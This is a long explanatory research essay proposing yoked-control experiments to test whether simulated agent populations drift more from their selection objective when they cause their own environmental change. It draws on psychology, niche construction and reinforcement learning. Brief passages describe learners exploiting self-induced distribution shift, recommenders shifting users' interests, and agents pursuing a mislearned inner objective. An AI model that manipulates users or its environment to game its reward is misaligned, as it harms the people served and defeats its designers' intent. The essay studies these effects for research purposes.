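# Yoked-control experiments on whether agent populations drift more when they cause their own change of environment

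## The question and the origin of the yoked control

A yoked control is an experimental subject that receives the same events as a partner, at the same moments, but has no influence over them. Psychologists use yoked controls to separate the effect of an event from the effect of controlling it. They can also be used to study populations of learning agents, which may be animals, simulated organisms or trained software. Agents that selection has made good at one task can become bad at it when their environment changes. Either the agents or something outside them may cause the change, and a yoked control can help test whether the cause affects how much worse they become at the task.

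Agents may drift no further in an environment they changed themselves than in an identical one they did not cause, in which case the new conditions explain all of the drift. Alternatively, causing the change may increase the drift or reduce it. To find out, an experimenter can let one population alter its environment, record that environment as it unfolds, and replay the recording to a matched population that cannot alter it. The population whose behaviour shapes the recording is the author population, and the one that receives the recording is the yoked population.

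### Shifts, objectives and learning inside selection

An exogenous shift is a change in conditions that would have happened whatever the agents in question did, such as a hospital's patients growing older as the surrounding population ages. An endogenous shift is a change that the agents' own behaviour caused. If the hospital installs software that sorts patients by predicted urgency, and the sorting alters who turns up and when, that shift is endogenous. Both examples come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of predictive models that influence the outcomes they forecast.

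To tell the two kinds of shift apart, one asks whether the change would have happened anyway. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, apply this test to a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads. Winter would have come without the program. But if the program warns drivers and the warnings work, crashes become rarer, and the program has changed its own data. Krueger and colleagues stress that a self-caused shift is neither good nor bad in itself, and the crash warnings support this, since their purpose was to reduce crashes. So one shouldn't assume that a population that changes its environment will do worse at its original task, because the change might have made the task easier.

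An agent's task depends on what selected it. Suppose a shepherd breeds only from the dogs that bring in the most sheep. The number of sheep brought in is the outer objective, the criterion by which an outer process (evolution, training or, here, the shepherd) selects agents. The dogs don't know this criterion, but each also learns during its own life from food, praise and the pleasure of the chase. This is nested optimisation, in which an outer process selects agents that then improve their own behaviour using whatever signals they have. Those signals probably agree well with the sheep count on the farm where the dogs were bred, but they may not on a different farm.

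Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, develop a stricter version of the idea for neural networks. They call the outer criterion the base objective. They count a trained network as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That inner objective need not match the base objective. They imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors and one whose objective is to reach red things score equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second agent will navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

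Drift is how far an agent's behaviour falls short of what would score best on the outer objective in the same environment. (It is unrelated to genetic drift in biology, which is random change in gene frequencies.) Neither agent drifts in the old mazes, but the one that likes red drifts a great deal in the new maze, no matter who repainted the doors. Testing whether it matters who causes the change would require letting the agent do the painting. An agent that likes red might well paint more things red, and so create the kind of environment in which liking red makes it drift.

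An outer training process can also select for learners that change their own environment. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a small problem in which a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the intended answer is to guess zero for both. However, a guess above 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other less variable at the next step, which lowers future penalties. Ordinary learners, trained step by step, did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With the same penalty, the learners could now come to exploit the effect heavily. In a simulated news service, recommenders under the same outer loop changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further. Whether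 a population alters its environment may therefore depend on its selection history, and populations that do may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

### The argument from evolution, and niche construction

The question matters because of an argument about human evolution that writers on AI safety use as a warning. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, and it worked through drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which led to reproduction in the environment of the time. Humans then invented contraception and refined food, and the same drives now serve reproduction less well. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses birth control and candy as examples. In the book condensed in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value,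 and connect such inventions with the far greater control that modern humans have over their environment. The online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes a version with condoms and good food, and the reply that the human population has still grown enormously.

In this story, humans came to live in a new world, and they also built it. Biologists call this kind of building niche construction. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines it as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's evolutionary niches, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. A beaver's dam makes a lake, and the lake changes selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. The dam can outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations inherit the altered pressures along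 with their genes. Biologists call this ecological inheritance.

To decide whether niche construction has occurred, and whether it has affected evolution, Laland and colleagues use three criteria:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences selection on some recipient organism, which may belong to the same population or to another species.
3. At least one recipient population evolves in response to the modification.

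Modifying conditions and altering selection are enough for a process to count as niche construction. Showing that the construction mattered for evolution also requires an evolved response, which is much harder to demonstrate. For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building changed the builder's evolution. The word "significantly" also leaves room for judgement, since everything an organism does alters its surroundings a little.

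Some human populations have adapted to environments they made, contrary to what the contraception story would lead one to expect. Dairy farming created selection for digesting milk in adulthood, and the relevant gene variants spread. Farming starchy foods did the same for extra copies of a gene for salivary amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Niche construction theory doesn't settle whether populations adapt better or worse to changes they cause. In some models, genes spread that would otherwise be harmful, or evolution lags behind the environment. But Laland and colleagues also suggest that populations may adapt faster through niche construction than under conditions they cannot modify, and propose testing this in nature or in computer simulations.

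A population can meet all three criteria even if it makes no difference that the population itself caused the change. If a neighbouring people had kept the cows and delivered the milk daily, selection for digesting milk would presumably have been much the same. Meeting the criteria shows that a modification happened and that something evolved because of it. Testing whether it matters who made the modification requires a comparison with a population that receives the same modification from another source.

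### Kittens, dogs and spinal cords

Experimental psychologists faced the same difficulty with single animals. An animal that acts on its surroundings also receives the results of its actions, so it differs from an idle animal both in what it does and in what happens to it. The yoked control separates these two differences. The experimenter pairs the animals and randomly assigns control to one member of each pair. Whenever the animal with control makes a certain response, both animals receive the same consequence at the same time, whatever the partner is doing. At the end, the experimenter takes the same measurement from both.

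Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known yoked-control experiment in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked freely. A mechanism transmitted its movements to the other, which rode around the carousel and could not walk on its own, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then set each kitten on a "visual cliff", which had a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden gave no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that vision develops through movements an animal makes itself.

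In 1970, Hein and colleagues ran a version that needs only one kitten, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. The kitten later passed the test using the first eye but failed it using the second. This design matches the two conditions closely because the same kitten undergoes both. But the original result has been hard to repeat, and a 1988 experiment suggested that the passengers had simply paid less attention to what they saw.

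The carousel has two groups, and Martin Seligman and Steven Maier added a third for their study of helplessness in dogs. In the main experiment of *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967), eight dogs hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head; otherwise the shock lasted 30 seconds. Eight yoked dogs also received shocks, but their panels did nothing. Eight others received no shocks and never entered the harness. Every dog then faced the same new problem, in a box with a barrier across the middle. The dogs that had been in the harness faced it a day after their shocks. The lights went out, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock. A dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or prevent it by jumping before it began.

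| Group | Shocks in the harness | Mean time to jump, from lights out | Mean failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable shock | 64, ended by a panel press | 27.00 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 64, panel without effect | 48.22 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | None | 25.93 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier tested the six worst yoked dogs again after a week, and five still failed every trial. The difference between the groups is large, although the groups are small and the experimenters had dropped two dogs from the controllable group that never learned to press the panel, which slightly compromises the random assignment.

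According to the 1967 paper, each shock to a yoked dog lasted as long as the average shock on that trial across the whole controllable group. The yoked dogs therefore received a sequence of shocks, 226 seconds in all, that no single dog need have produced. People tend to remember the yoking as tighter than this, and *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes each yoked dog as tied to a single partner, whose panel press ended the shock for both. Maier's later experiments with rats, which turn a wheel to stop a shock to the tail, do pair the animals one to one.

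Earlier experience of control also protected dogs against the effects of later inescapable shock. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier gave nine dogs escapable shock in the barrier box, then inescapable shock in the harness, then escapable shock in the barrier box again. These dogs went on escaping, while dogs that had started with the inescapable shock did badly. To test whether the protection came from control or just from having met shock in the box before, the experimenters gave nine more dogs a first session in the box with inescapable shocks of matching average duration. Those dogs did as badly as the ones with no first session.

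All three groups are needed to separate the effects of the shock from the effects of having no control over it. Baratta and colleagues complain that many studies of "uncontrollable stress" compare only animals given inescapable shock with animals given none. Some effects of shock do not depend on control. Rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less on their wheels whether or not they could stop the shocks.

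The unshocked group is just as necessary, because a difference between the other two groups doesn't show which of them changed. For decades Seligman and Maier thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Baratta and colleagues now hold nearly the reverse. Based on studies of rat brains, they argue that prolonged shock is debilitating by itself, through serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, and that learning to control the shock engages the prefrontal cortex, which inhibits those cells. The 1967 table fits both accounts, so experiments that blocked or activated parts of the circuit were needed to favour one.

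In a simpler preparation, controllable and uncontrollable shock had opposite effects on later learning. *Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments on rats whose spinal cords had been cut, so that the lower cord worked without the brain. A "master" rat received a shock to one hind leg whenever the leg was extended, and over 30 minutes it held the leg up for longer and longer. A yoked rat received the same shocks as its master, regardless of its own leg's position, and showed no such change. All the rats, along with a group that had received no earlier shocks, were then tested with controllable shock, which the researchers adjusted so that every rat's first flexion was equally strong. The master rats learned faster than the previously unshocked rats. The yoked rats failed to learn, although they responded at a high rate and repeatedly experienced the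 link between leg position and shock.

The design depends mainly on the common test at the end, when the master and its partner face identical conditions. During training, the two can come to behave differently without either having learned anything. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) accept this objection to earlier spinal experiments in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*. In the common test, only their histories can explain a difference between them. Grau and colleagues also found that the yoked shocks need not come from a live master's session. Six minutes of shocks from a computer program that imitated a typical master's schedule impaired learning for up to 48 hours.

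Machine-learning researchers have since adapted the carousel experiment. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two networks learning to play Atari games. Only the active network played, but both trained on the resulting data in exactly the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one. In a stricter version, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original, and kept training the copy on games that the original played. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. This is close to the control a population experiment needs, in which a matched learner is trained on another's history, but here the agents' play affected only the training data, and the rules of the game never changed.

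### Why a stable world is the wrong comparison

The obvious experiment, which has no yoking, compares drift in a population that can change its world with drift in a population whose world stays the same. If the first population drifts more, the experimenter can't tell whether that is because it caused the change or because its world changed at all.

The drift of a population that changed its world can be split into three parts: *b*, the drift it would show in an unchanged world; *m*, the extra drift from meeting the new conditions; and *c*, the extra drift, possibly negative, from having caused them. This assumes that the parts add up, which they won't if the same change affects some populations more than others. The population that changed its world then drifts by *b* + *m* + *c*, while the population in the stable world drifts by *b*, so the difference between them is *m* + *c*. This comparison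 can't separate *m* from *c*, because every population that caused the change also met it, and no other population did either. Running more populations would only make the estimate of *m* + *c* more precise.

A population whose environment changes for outside reasons is not a much better comparison, unless the change is the same. Organisms modify their surroundings in nonrandom ways, as Laland and colleagues stress, so a population that went through a drought can't serve as the comparison for one that built a dam. And if selection can favour agents that alter their world, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, then populations that happened to build things were probably different from the others before they built anything. A yoked population starts out matched to the author population and goes through the same change, so its drift is *b* + *m*. Subtracting this from the author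 population's drift leaves *c*, the author-yoked difference.

Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiment with dogs shows how misleading a comparison without a yoked group can be. The dogs with a working panel are the authors, since their presses decided how long each shock lasted, and time to jump the barrier can stand in for drift. They took 27.00 seconds and the unshocked dogs took 25.93, so *m* + *c* is about one second. The yoked dogs took 48.22 seconds. If the two effects simply add, meeting the shocks added about 22 seconds and controlling them removed about 21. Without the yoked group, Seligman and Maier would have seen only the one-second gap and could reasonably have concluded that neither the shocks nor the panel had any effect.

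## Building the population and measuring its drift

To estimate *c*, the extra drift that comes from causing a change, an experimenter needs a population that can change its world and may do worse at its task as a result. A simulated population needs four features for this:

1. A fixed outer objective, which stays the same in every generation.
2. Learning within each lifetime from an inherited inner reward, a signal that an agent is born with and learns to increase.
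3. Behaviour that alters the environment.
4. Alterations that outlast the agents who made them.

If agents learned directly from the outer objective, no other signal could lead them away from it. If their changes to the environment disappeared when they died, every generation would start in the original environment, and the experimenter would have no long history of change to record.

Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, came close to building such a population. Their agents live on a grid with a nourishing crop, a weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that is easy to gather but worth little. A group of four learned by trial and error to clear the weeds in summer and to spread seeds and water in winter. When the researchers made the wild plant scarce, the agents took up farming, and they kept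 farming after it became common again. But the grid resets every 1,024 steps, so no field survives for later learners, and farming must persist through the agents' habits. In the runs with births and deaths, agents multiply when their total reward is high enough. They also learn from this reward, so their inner reward can't diverge from the outer objective.

### A population of foragers

Suppose that simulated foragers each live for 100 meals. The experimenter adds up the energy in each forager's meals, and the foragers with the highest totals become the parents of the next generation. The outer objective is therefore the energy a forager gathers in its lifetime.

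Each forager learns from an inner reward, not from this total. The reward has two parts, one for the sweetness of a meal and one for the fullness that follows. Fullness tracks energy, but it arrives late and varies from meal to meal, whereas sweetness is immediate. A child inherits the strength of both parts from its parent, with small random changes, but it inherits none of its parent's habits and has to learn what to eat by trial and error.

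Two foods grow wild. Leaves have 2 units of sweetness and 4 of energy, and fruit has 6 of sweetness and 10 of energy. Selection favours a strong taste for sweetness because it helps young foragers quickly learn to choose fruit. But foragers can also refine fruit into syrup, which has 9 units of sweetness and only 5 of energy. A forager that discovers the recipe leaves it in a shared store, where later generations find it. The taste that led earlier foragers to fruit now leads these generations to syrup. Selection may eventually correct this by strengthening the reward for fullness, but that takes generations, and foragers may keep adding new recipes in the meantime.

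The store of recipes is part of the environment. An experimenter can therefore also give the recipes to a population that never invented them.

### Fixing the objective

One objection to the evolution argument is that natural selection has no fixed objective for a species to fall short of. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait can change. Pale peppered moths were well hidden from birds until factories blackened some English towns. Dark moths then had the advantage, and lost it when the air cleared. Selection can also reverse without any outside change. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread while their rivals are vulnerable, but once every survivor is immune, bacteria that don't use resources to make the toxin do better.

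Selective breeding is another example of this. Suppose a breeder who prefers pale moths has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for paleness and 80 of a variant for darkness. The breeder lets 80 of the moths breed, choosing mostly pale ones, and they pass on 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark, or 45 for each original pale copy and 32.5 for each dark one. These two numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure only the breeder's preference. If the breeder had preferred some other trait, the variant for that trait would have had the higher fitness.

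The objection is a good one against attempts to measure drift in nature, where nobody wrote down a criterion, but it does not apply to the forager experiment. There the experimenter sets the criterion, and energy over 100 meals decides who becomes a parent in every generation. The traits this rule favours may still change, since a strong taste for sweetness helps before syrup appears and hurts afterwards. Go players likewise meet new tactics while what counts as winning stays the same. The objection is consistent with this, since it contrasts evolution with training a program to classify pictures, where people keep the same criterion throughout.

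An experimenter who wanted a reward closer to biological fitness could use the one proposed in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025). An agent receives a reward of 1 for every related genotype still alive, scaled by how much genetic code the two share.

However, fixing the objective makes the simulation less like nature. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) argues that permanent objectives chosen by the modeller steer behaviour and may not suit new conditions, so it uses survival as the test of success instead. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, also avoid ranking their agents. Each agent's energy level sets its chances of reproducing and dying, so the population can grow or shrink. Foragers under a fixed rule can change which tastes selection favours, but selection will still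 favour gaining energy. A real species that alters its surroundings may alter almost everything about how selection acts on it.

The foragers also can't die out, because the experimenter fills every generation. This is an advantage for a first experiment, since an author population that died out halfway would leave its yoked partner with half a recording. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy used for movement, all ten of their trial populations went extinct.

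### Agents that inherit their rewards

Researchers have combined evolution with learning in simulated populations since the early 1990s. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave their organisms no feedback except natural selection. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them.

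An inherited reward can serve the outer objective well without resembling it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, where fitness is any score the experimenter chooses. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. To find the optimal reward, they tried 3,240 reward functions. Many did better than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents that were too averse to thirst kept drinking and did not eat often enough.

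In a second experiment the food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function in that version rewarded agents for opening even empty boxes. Agents practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could exploit the food as soon as it arrived. So an experimenter can't measure drift by checking how closely an inherited reward function resembles the outer objective. In the wild, a forager that cares only about sweetness may well gather more energy than one that learns only from fullness.

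Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is the nearest existing model for the foragers. Their agents inherit one weight for eating and one for movement, each with a small mutation, and every newborn starts with a random neural network. Over 300 to 400 generations, eating became rewarding in all five runs. Movement became slightly unpleasant in three runs and strongly rewarding in two, although it always used energy. When the researchers added a poisonous food, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, but the populations survived. In a follow-up with predators, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), prey commonly evolved a fear-like negative reward for seeing a predator, but in some cases the reward was positive.

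One run of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, with 100 to 200 agents alive at a time, takes 10 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so running dozens of populations is practical. The populations are easy to copy because their entire state is a set of numbers in memory. The copies should run on the same type of hardware, because Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, found that learners with identical random seeds did not give exactly the same results on different types of processor. The populations' main weakness is their simplicity. The agents have small networks and few possible actions, and they pass on tastes but not knowledge.

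### Learners that pass on what they know

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied how reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, pass knowledge between generations. Each new agent learns in its own copy of the environment, alongside members of the previous generation that still act but no longer learn. The new agent receives no reward for imitation and has no access to its predecessors' networks, so it can learn from them only by watching. The chance that it sees them on any step falls steadily from 1 to 0 over its lifetime.

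Cook and colleagues built two versions. In the in-context version, a generation lasts for one episode, which consists of several attempts at the same task. The network's weights stay fixed, and the agent improves only through its internal memory. The network first has to learn to do this in a separate training phase, with a demonstrator that can see the answer but makes errors. After this training, the best agent of each generation repeats its final attempt for the next generation to watch. In the in-weights version, a generation lasts for a whole training run. Every agent starts from random weights, and learning changes those weights. Cook and colleagues compare the in-context version to gaining knowledge and the in-weights version to gaining skill.

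They used three tasks. In Memory Sequence, the agent guesses a hidden sequence of digits one at a time, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each error. In Goal Sequence, it walks around a seven-by-seven grid and must reach three types of goal in the right order, though it sees only the nine cells in front of it. The third is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the agent looks for a short route through a set of cities when some or all of their locations are hidden.

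Later generations would be expected to do better simply because more learning has taken place by then. Cook and colleagues therefore compared them with a lone learner that had the same total experience. If there are *G* generations of *T* steps each, then culture has accumulated only if

score of generation *G* after *T* steps of its own > score of one lone agent after *G* × *T* steps.

The generations did better than the lone learners on several tasks. In the in-weights version of Memory Sequence, the second generation outscored an agent that had trained alone for five generations' worth of steps. On the salesperson problem, the second generation also passed such an agent, and later generations improved little. The in-context agents beat lone learners on all three tasks, although on the salesperson problem the comparison is with a lone agent trained on shorter episodes, because the one trained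 on full-length episodes learned almost nothing. The formula seems to count only one agent's steps per generation, but each generation had between three and eight members and, in most tasks, only the best served as the model for the next. Some of the advantage may come from training several agents and selecting the best.

Cook and colleagues think lone learners fall behind because they settle too early on whatever they learned first. In Memory Sequence, resetting the last two layers of a lone learner's network helped, and combining resets with generations helped more. They also found that when the demonstrator in the training phase was too accurate, agents relied on it too much and did worse later. When it was too random, they never learned to use other agents' behaviour.

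Most of these experiments took under half an hour on one to four graphics processors, so they need even less computation than the evolved populations and are just as easy to copy. As they stand, they can't show the kind of drift at issue here, because the agents make no lasting changes to their environment and their reward is also used to choose the best of each generation. An experimenter could separate reward from selection by rewarding learners for sweetness and choosing the agents they watch by energy.

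Later work has extended the idea. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes learners that passed on partial knowledge over ten generations in each of ten games. Scores rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, but in two games a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one, because each learner had only one teacher. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports on groups of human players whose first generation included machines. In 9 of 15 such groups, people went on learning the machines' best strategy in every later generation, after the machines had gone. Recipes in the forager world should persist in the same way, whether or not they are good for the foragers. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) found that agents can pick up flexible knowledge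 of how their world works from an expert's behaviour without inferring what the expert is thinking.

### Groups of language-model agents

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies these ideas to training language models, using conversations between a teacher and a student as tasks. Groups of language-model agents could also serve as the population in a drift experiment. They can write recipes down, argue about them and build on one another's notes. Of the three kinds of population, they most resemble the AI systems people use.

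Language models are harder to control, however. An experimenter can read a forager's taste for sweetness as a number, but a language model has no such number, and each generation inherits some mixture of weights, instructions and notes. Language models have also read a great deal about sugar, and might avoid syrup because they know refined food is bad for them rather than because of their history in the simulation, so the foods would need unfamiliar names and properties. Every action requires a pass through a very large network, which limits the number of populations an experimenter can run. Copying is exact only if the experimenter holds the model's weights, since a company may update or withdraw an online model. Drift would also need a different score, because *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal drift" to mean a temporary subgoal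 crowding out the overall task within a single job.

The evolved foragers, with a store of recipes added to their environment, are the best choice for a first experiment. Their inner reward is explicit, selection can change it, and making a matched copy takes only computing time. Language-model agents would make more sense as a follow-up, once the experimenter knows roughly how large an effect to look for.

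### Drift as a shortfall

Let *S* be the average energy that the foragers in a population gather per lifetime, and *H* the highest amount that a forager could have gathered in the same environment. Drift is the difference:

*D* = *H* − *S*

Here the environment includes the recipes and everything else the population has made. *H* is the best one forager could do by choosing differently in that environment, without building a better one. Without this restriction, an author population would have a higher *H* than its yoked partner just because it could have left the environment alone, so the same diet would count as more drift in the author population.

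A fall in *S* does not by itself show drift. In the table below, the foragers miss five of their 100 meals in every world. They eat only fruit in the first two worlds and only syrup in the last two.

| World | Highest possible energy (*H*) | Energy gathered (*S*) | Drift (*D*) | Drift as a share of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| A blight halves the energy in fruit | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
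| Syrup, with plenty of fruit left | 1,000 | 475 | 525 | 52.5% |
| Syrup, with fruit left for only 60 meals | 800 | 475 | 325 | 40.6% |

The raw score halves in all three changed worlds. After the blight, the foragers still choose the best food available, so the entire fall comes from the world being poorer. In the world with syrup and plenty of fruit, the foragers' choices cause the whole fall, because the world is as rich as before. Both causes are present in the last world, where refining has used up so much fruit that even a perfect forager could gather only 800 units, from 60 meals of fruit and 40 of syrup. Of the 475 units lost since the wild state, 200 come from this lower maximum and 275 from additional drift. In general, the fall in *S* equals the fall in *H* plus the rise in *D*.

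The blight also halves the drift, from 50 to 25, although the foragers choose exactly as before. Drift as a share of *H* stays at 5%, so it is the better measure for comparing worlds of different richness. An author population and its yoked partner should have the same *H*, so *H* cancels when the yoked population's *D* is subtracted from the author population's. The difference is the yoked population's energy minus the author population's. The experimenter still needs *H* to know whether both populations have drifted, and how far.

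In this example, *H* can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger world, where foragers must also find their food, the experimenter would have to estimate it, for instance by training new agents for much longer and taking the best score any of them achieves. Singh and colleagues showed that the best agents may not be those rewarded with the outer objective itself, so trying several rewards may improve the estimate. If the estimate of *H* is too low, the measured drift will be too small and may even be negative.

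### Two further measures

*D* doesn't distinguish a forager with the wrong tastes from one that has the right tastes but can't find the fruit. The five missed meals in the wild count as drift, though they have nothing to do with sweetness. Populations with different histories may also differ in *D* because they currently live in different worlds. Putting all populations in a shared test environment at the end of the experiment removes this last difference, much as the common test did for Grau's rats. The experimenter can test adults with their learning switched off to measure their acquired habits, and newborns that learn from scratch to measure their inherited tastes.

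*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) provides a precedent for scoring every agent by the same standards. Language models write new reward functions, each used to train a separate agent, and the researchers score every agent under every reward in the population. Because the rewards have different scales, they rescale the scores under each one to a range from 0 to 1. The foragers need only one standard, energy, but an experimenter could add others to find out what a drifting population has become good at instead.

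The result may depend heavily on what the test contains. Metoyer used a computer search to find an inner reward that helped agents with two puzzle tasks and also with a third that was not used in the search. When Metoyer added an action that reset the agents' internal needs and so gave them immediate reward, the average success rate over training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136. A test with only leaves and fruit could similarly hide drift in a population whose taste for sweetness would ruin it as soon as syrup appeared. The shared test should therefore include syrup, and preferably some sweet foods that none of the populations has encountered.

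The other measure is a direct choice between sweetness and energy. After letting a forager try both fruit and syrup, the experimenter repeatedly offers them side by side and counts how often it takes the syrup. Two more pairs help to rule out other explanations. Fruit is both sweeter and higher in energy than leaves, so a forager that often takes the leaves has failed to learn. A pair of equally sweet foods with different amounts of energy shows whether the forager responds to energy at all.

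The experimenter can also vary the energy in the syrup to measure how much energy a forager will give up for sweetness. Suppose a forager chooses fruit and a syrup with 7 units of energy equally often. It will give up 3 units of energy for 3 extra units of sweetness, or one for one. It will still prefer fruit to ordinary syrup, which has only 5 units of energy. A forager that chooses the syrup even when it contains no energy will give up at least 10 units of energy for the same 3 units of sweetness.

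## Recording the environment and replaying it

A population of foragers changes its world by inventing recipes and by using up fruit. To give the same world to a second population, an experimenter has to:

1. decide what belongs to the population and what belongs to its environment;
2. record the environment while the author population lives in it;
3. choose how often to update the yoked population's environment from the recording;
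4. stop the yoked population from altering what it receives;
5. check that the replay delivered what the recording contains.

### Where the population ends

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) contains a formal rule for drawing the line around a learning program. The endogenous part of the program's world is whatever its actions may affect, and the rest is exogenous. For the author foragers, recipes and fruit are endogenous and the weather is exogenous. Let *E*(*t*) be the environment at time *t*, *A*(*t*) the author population's actions and *U*(*t*) chance events such as the weather. The author population's environment then develops as

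*E*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*E*(*t*), *A*(*t*), *U*(*t*)).

The yoked population receives the same sequence *E*(1), *E*(2), *E*(3) and so on, whatever it does, so recipes and fruit become exogenous inputs. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) describes learners whose state has one component they can affect and another that consists of the outside inputs so far, such as customers' requests to a data centre. A yoked forager can affect what it eats and learns, but the recipes and fruit come from the recording.

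Recipes belong in the environment because they outlast their inventors, and fruit belongs there because refining uses it up. The other foragers belong in the population because selection depends on how they compare with one another.

The experiment would address a different question if the experimenter recorded only the recipes and let each population deplete its own fruit. A yoked population that likes syrup will then use up its fruit making it, and so cause part of the change in its own environment. The comparison would test whether it matters who invented the recipes, but not whether it matters who made fruit scarce.

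If the experimenter also records the other foragers, each yoked forager is the only live one in its environment. The comparison would then test whether one forager's own share in the change matters. It probably wouldn't, because in a population of 200 even an author's share is tiny. The whole population's share could still matter a great deal, because the recipes a population invents tend to suit its tastes.

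### Making the recording

New recipes are rare, so the experimenter only needs to log each recipe and the generation and meal at which it entered the store. The fruit supply changes with every meal, but a forager is affected only by the choices in front of it, so the experimenter can record menus, the lists of foods that each forager could have had at each meal. With 200 foragers per generation, 100 meals per forager and 300 generations, there are six million menus. Each menu only marks a few foods as present or absent, which takes one byte, so the whole recording fits in about six megabytes.

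A replay can easily omit something that mattered to the original subjects. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, people moved around while the scene before their eyes moved with them and occasionally froze. They also sat and watched a replay of the scene from their own earlier session, and their brains responded much less to the freezes. But the researchers had removed head tilt from the replay to prevent nausea, so it lacked some of the original motion as well as the subjects' control over it. A few volunteers then watched a replay that included the tilt. Their responses were smaller too, which suggests that the missing motion did not explain the difference.

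The experimenter also has to choose the replay interval, the time between updates of the yoked population's environment. A menu can be updated at every meal. An environment too large to save that often, such as an archive shared by language-model agents, may need a longer interval, but this distorts the timing. If the interval is ten generations, a recipe invented just after one update reaches the yoked population almost ten generations late, and selection will have been acting on the author population's response to syrup in the meantime. To test whether an interval is short enough, the experimenter can rerun a few pairs with half the interval and see whether the results change.

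### Four things to replay

An experimenter can replay the states of the environment, the rules by which it changes, the agents' observations or their whole experiences. The choice determines what the yoked foragers can control.

| What the experimenter replays | What a yoked forager receives | What its choices still affect |
|---|---|---|
| States | The foods and recipes available at each meal | What it eats, gains and learns |
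| Transition rules | The rate at which fruit regrows and the fruit needed for syrup | What it eats, gains and learns, and how much fruit remains |
| Observations | The sights an author forager saw | Its movements and meals, but not what it sees next |
| Whole experiences | An author forager's sights, actions and rewards | Nothing, although it can still learn |

Developers of self-driving cars often replay states. In *DriveMLP* (2026), a learning program controls one car while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The researchers chose traffic that does not react because their reward compares the car with an expert's recorded drive. That drive would not be a valid standard if the other vehicles behaved differently. The foragers need fixed menus for a similar reason. The most energy a forager could have gathered, *H*, is the same in both populations only if both choose from the same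 foods.

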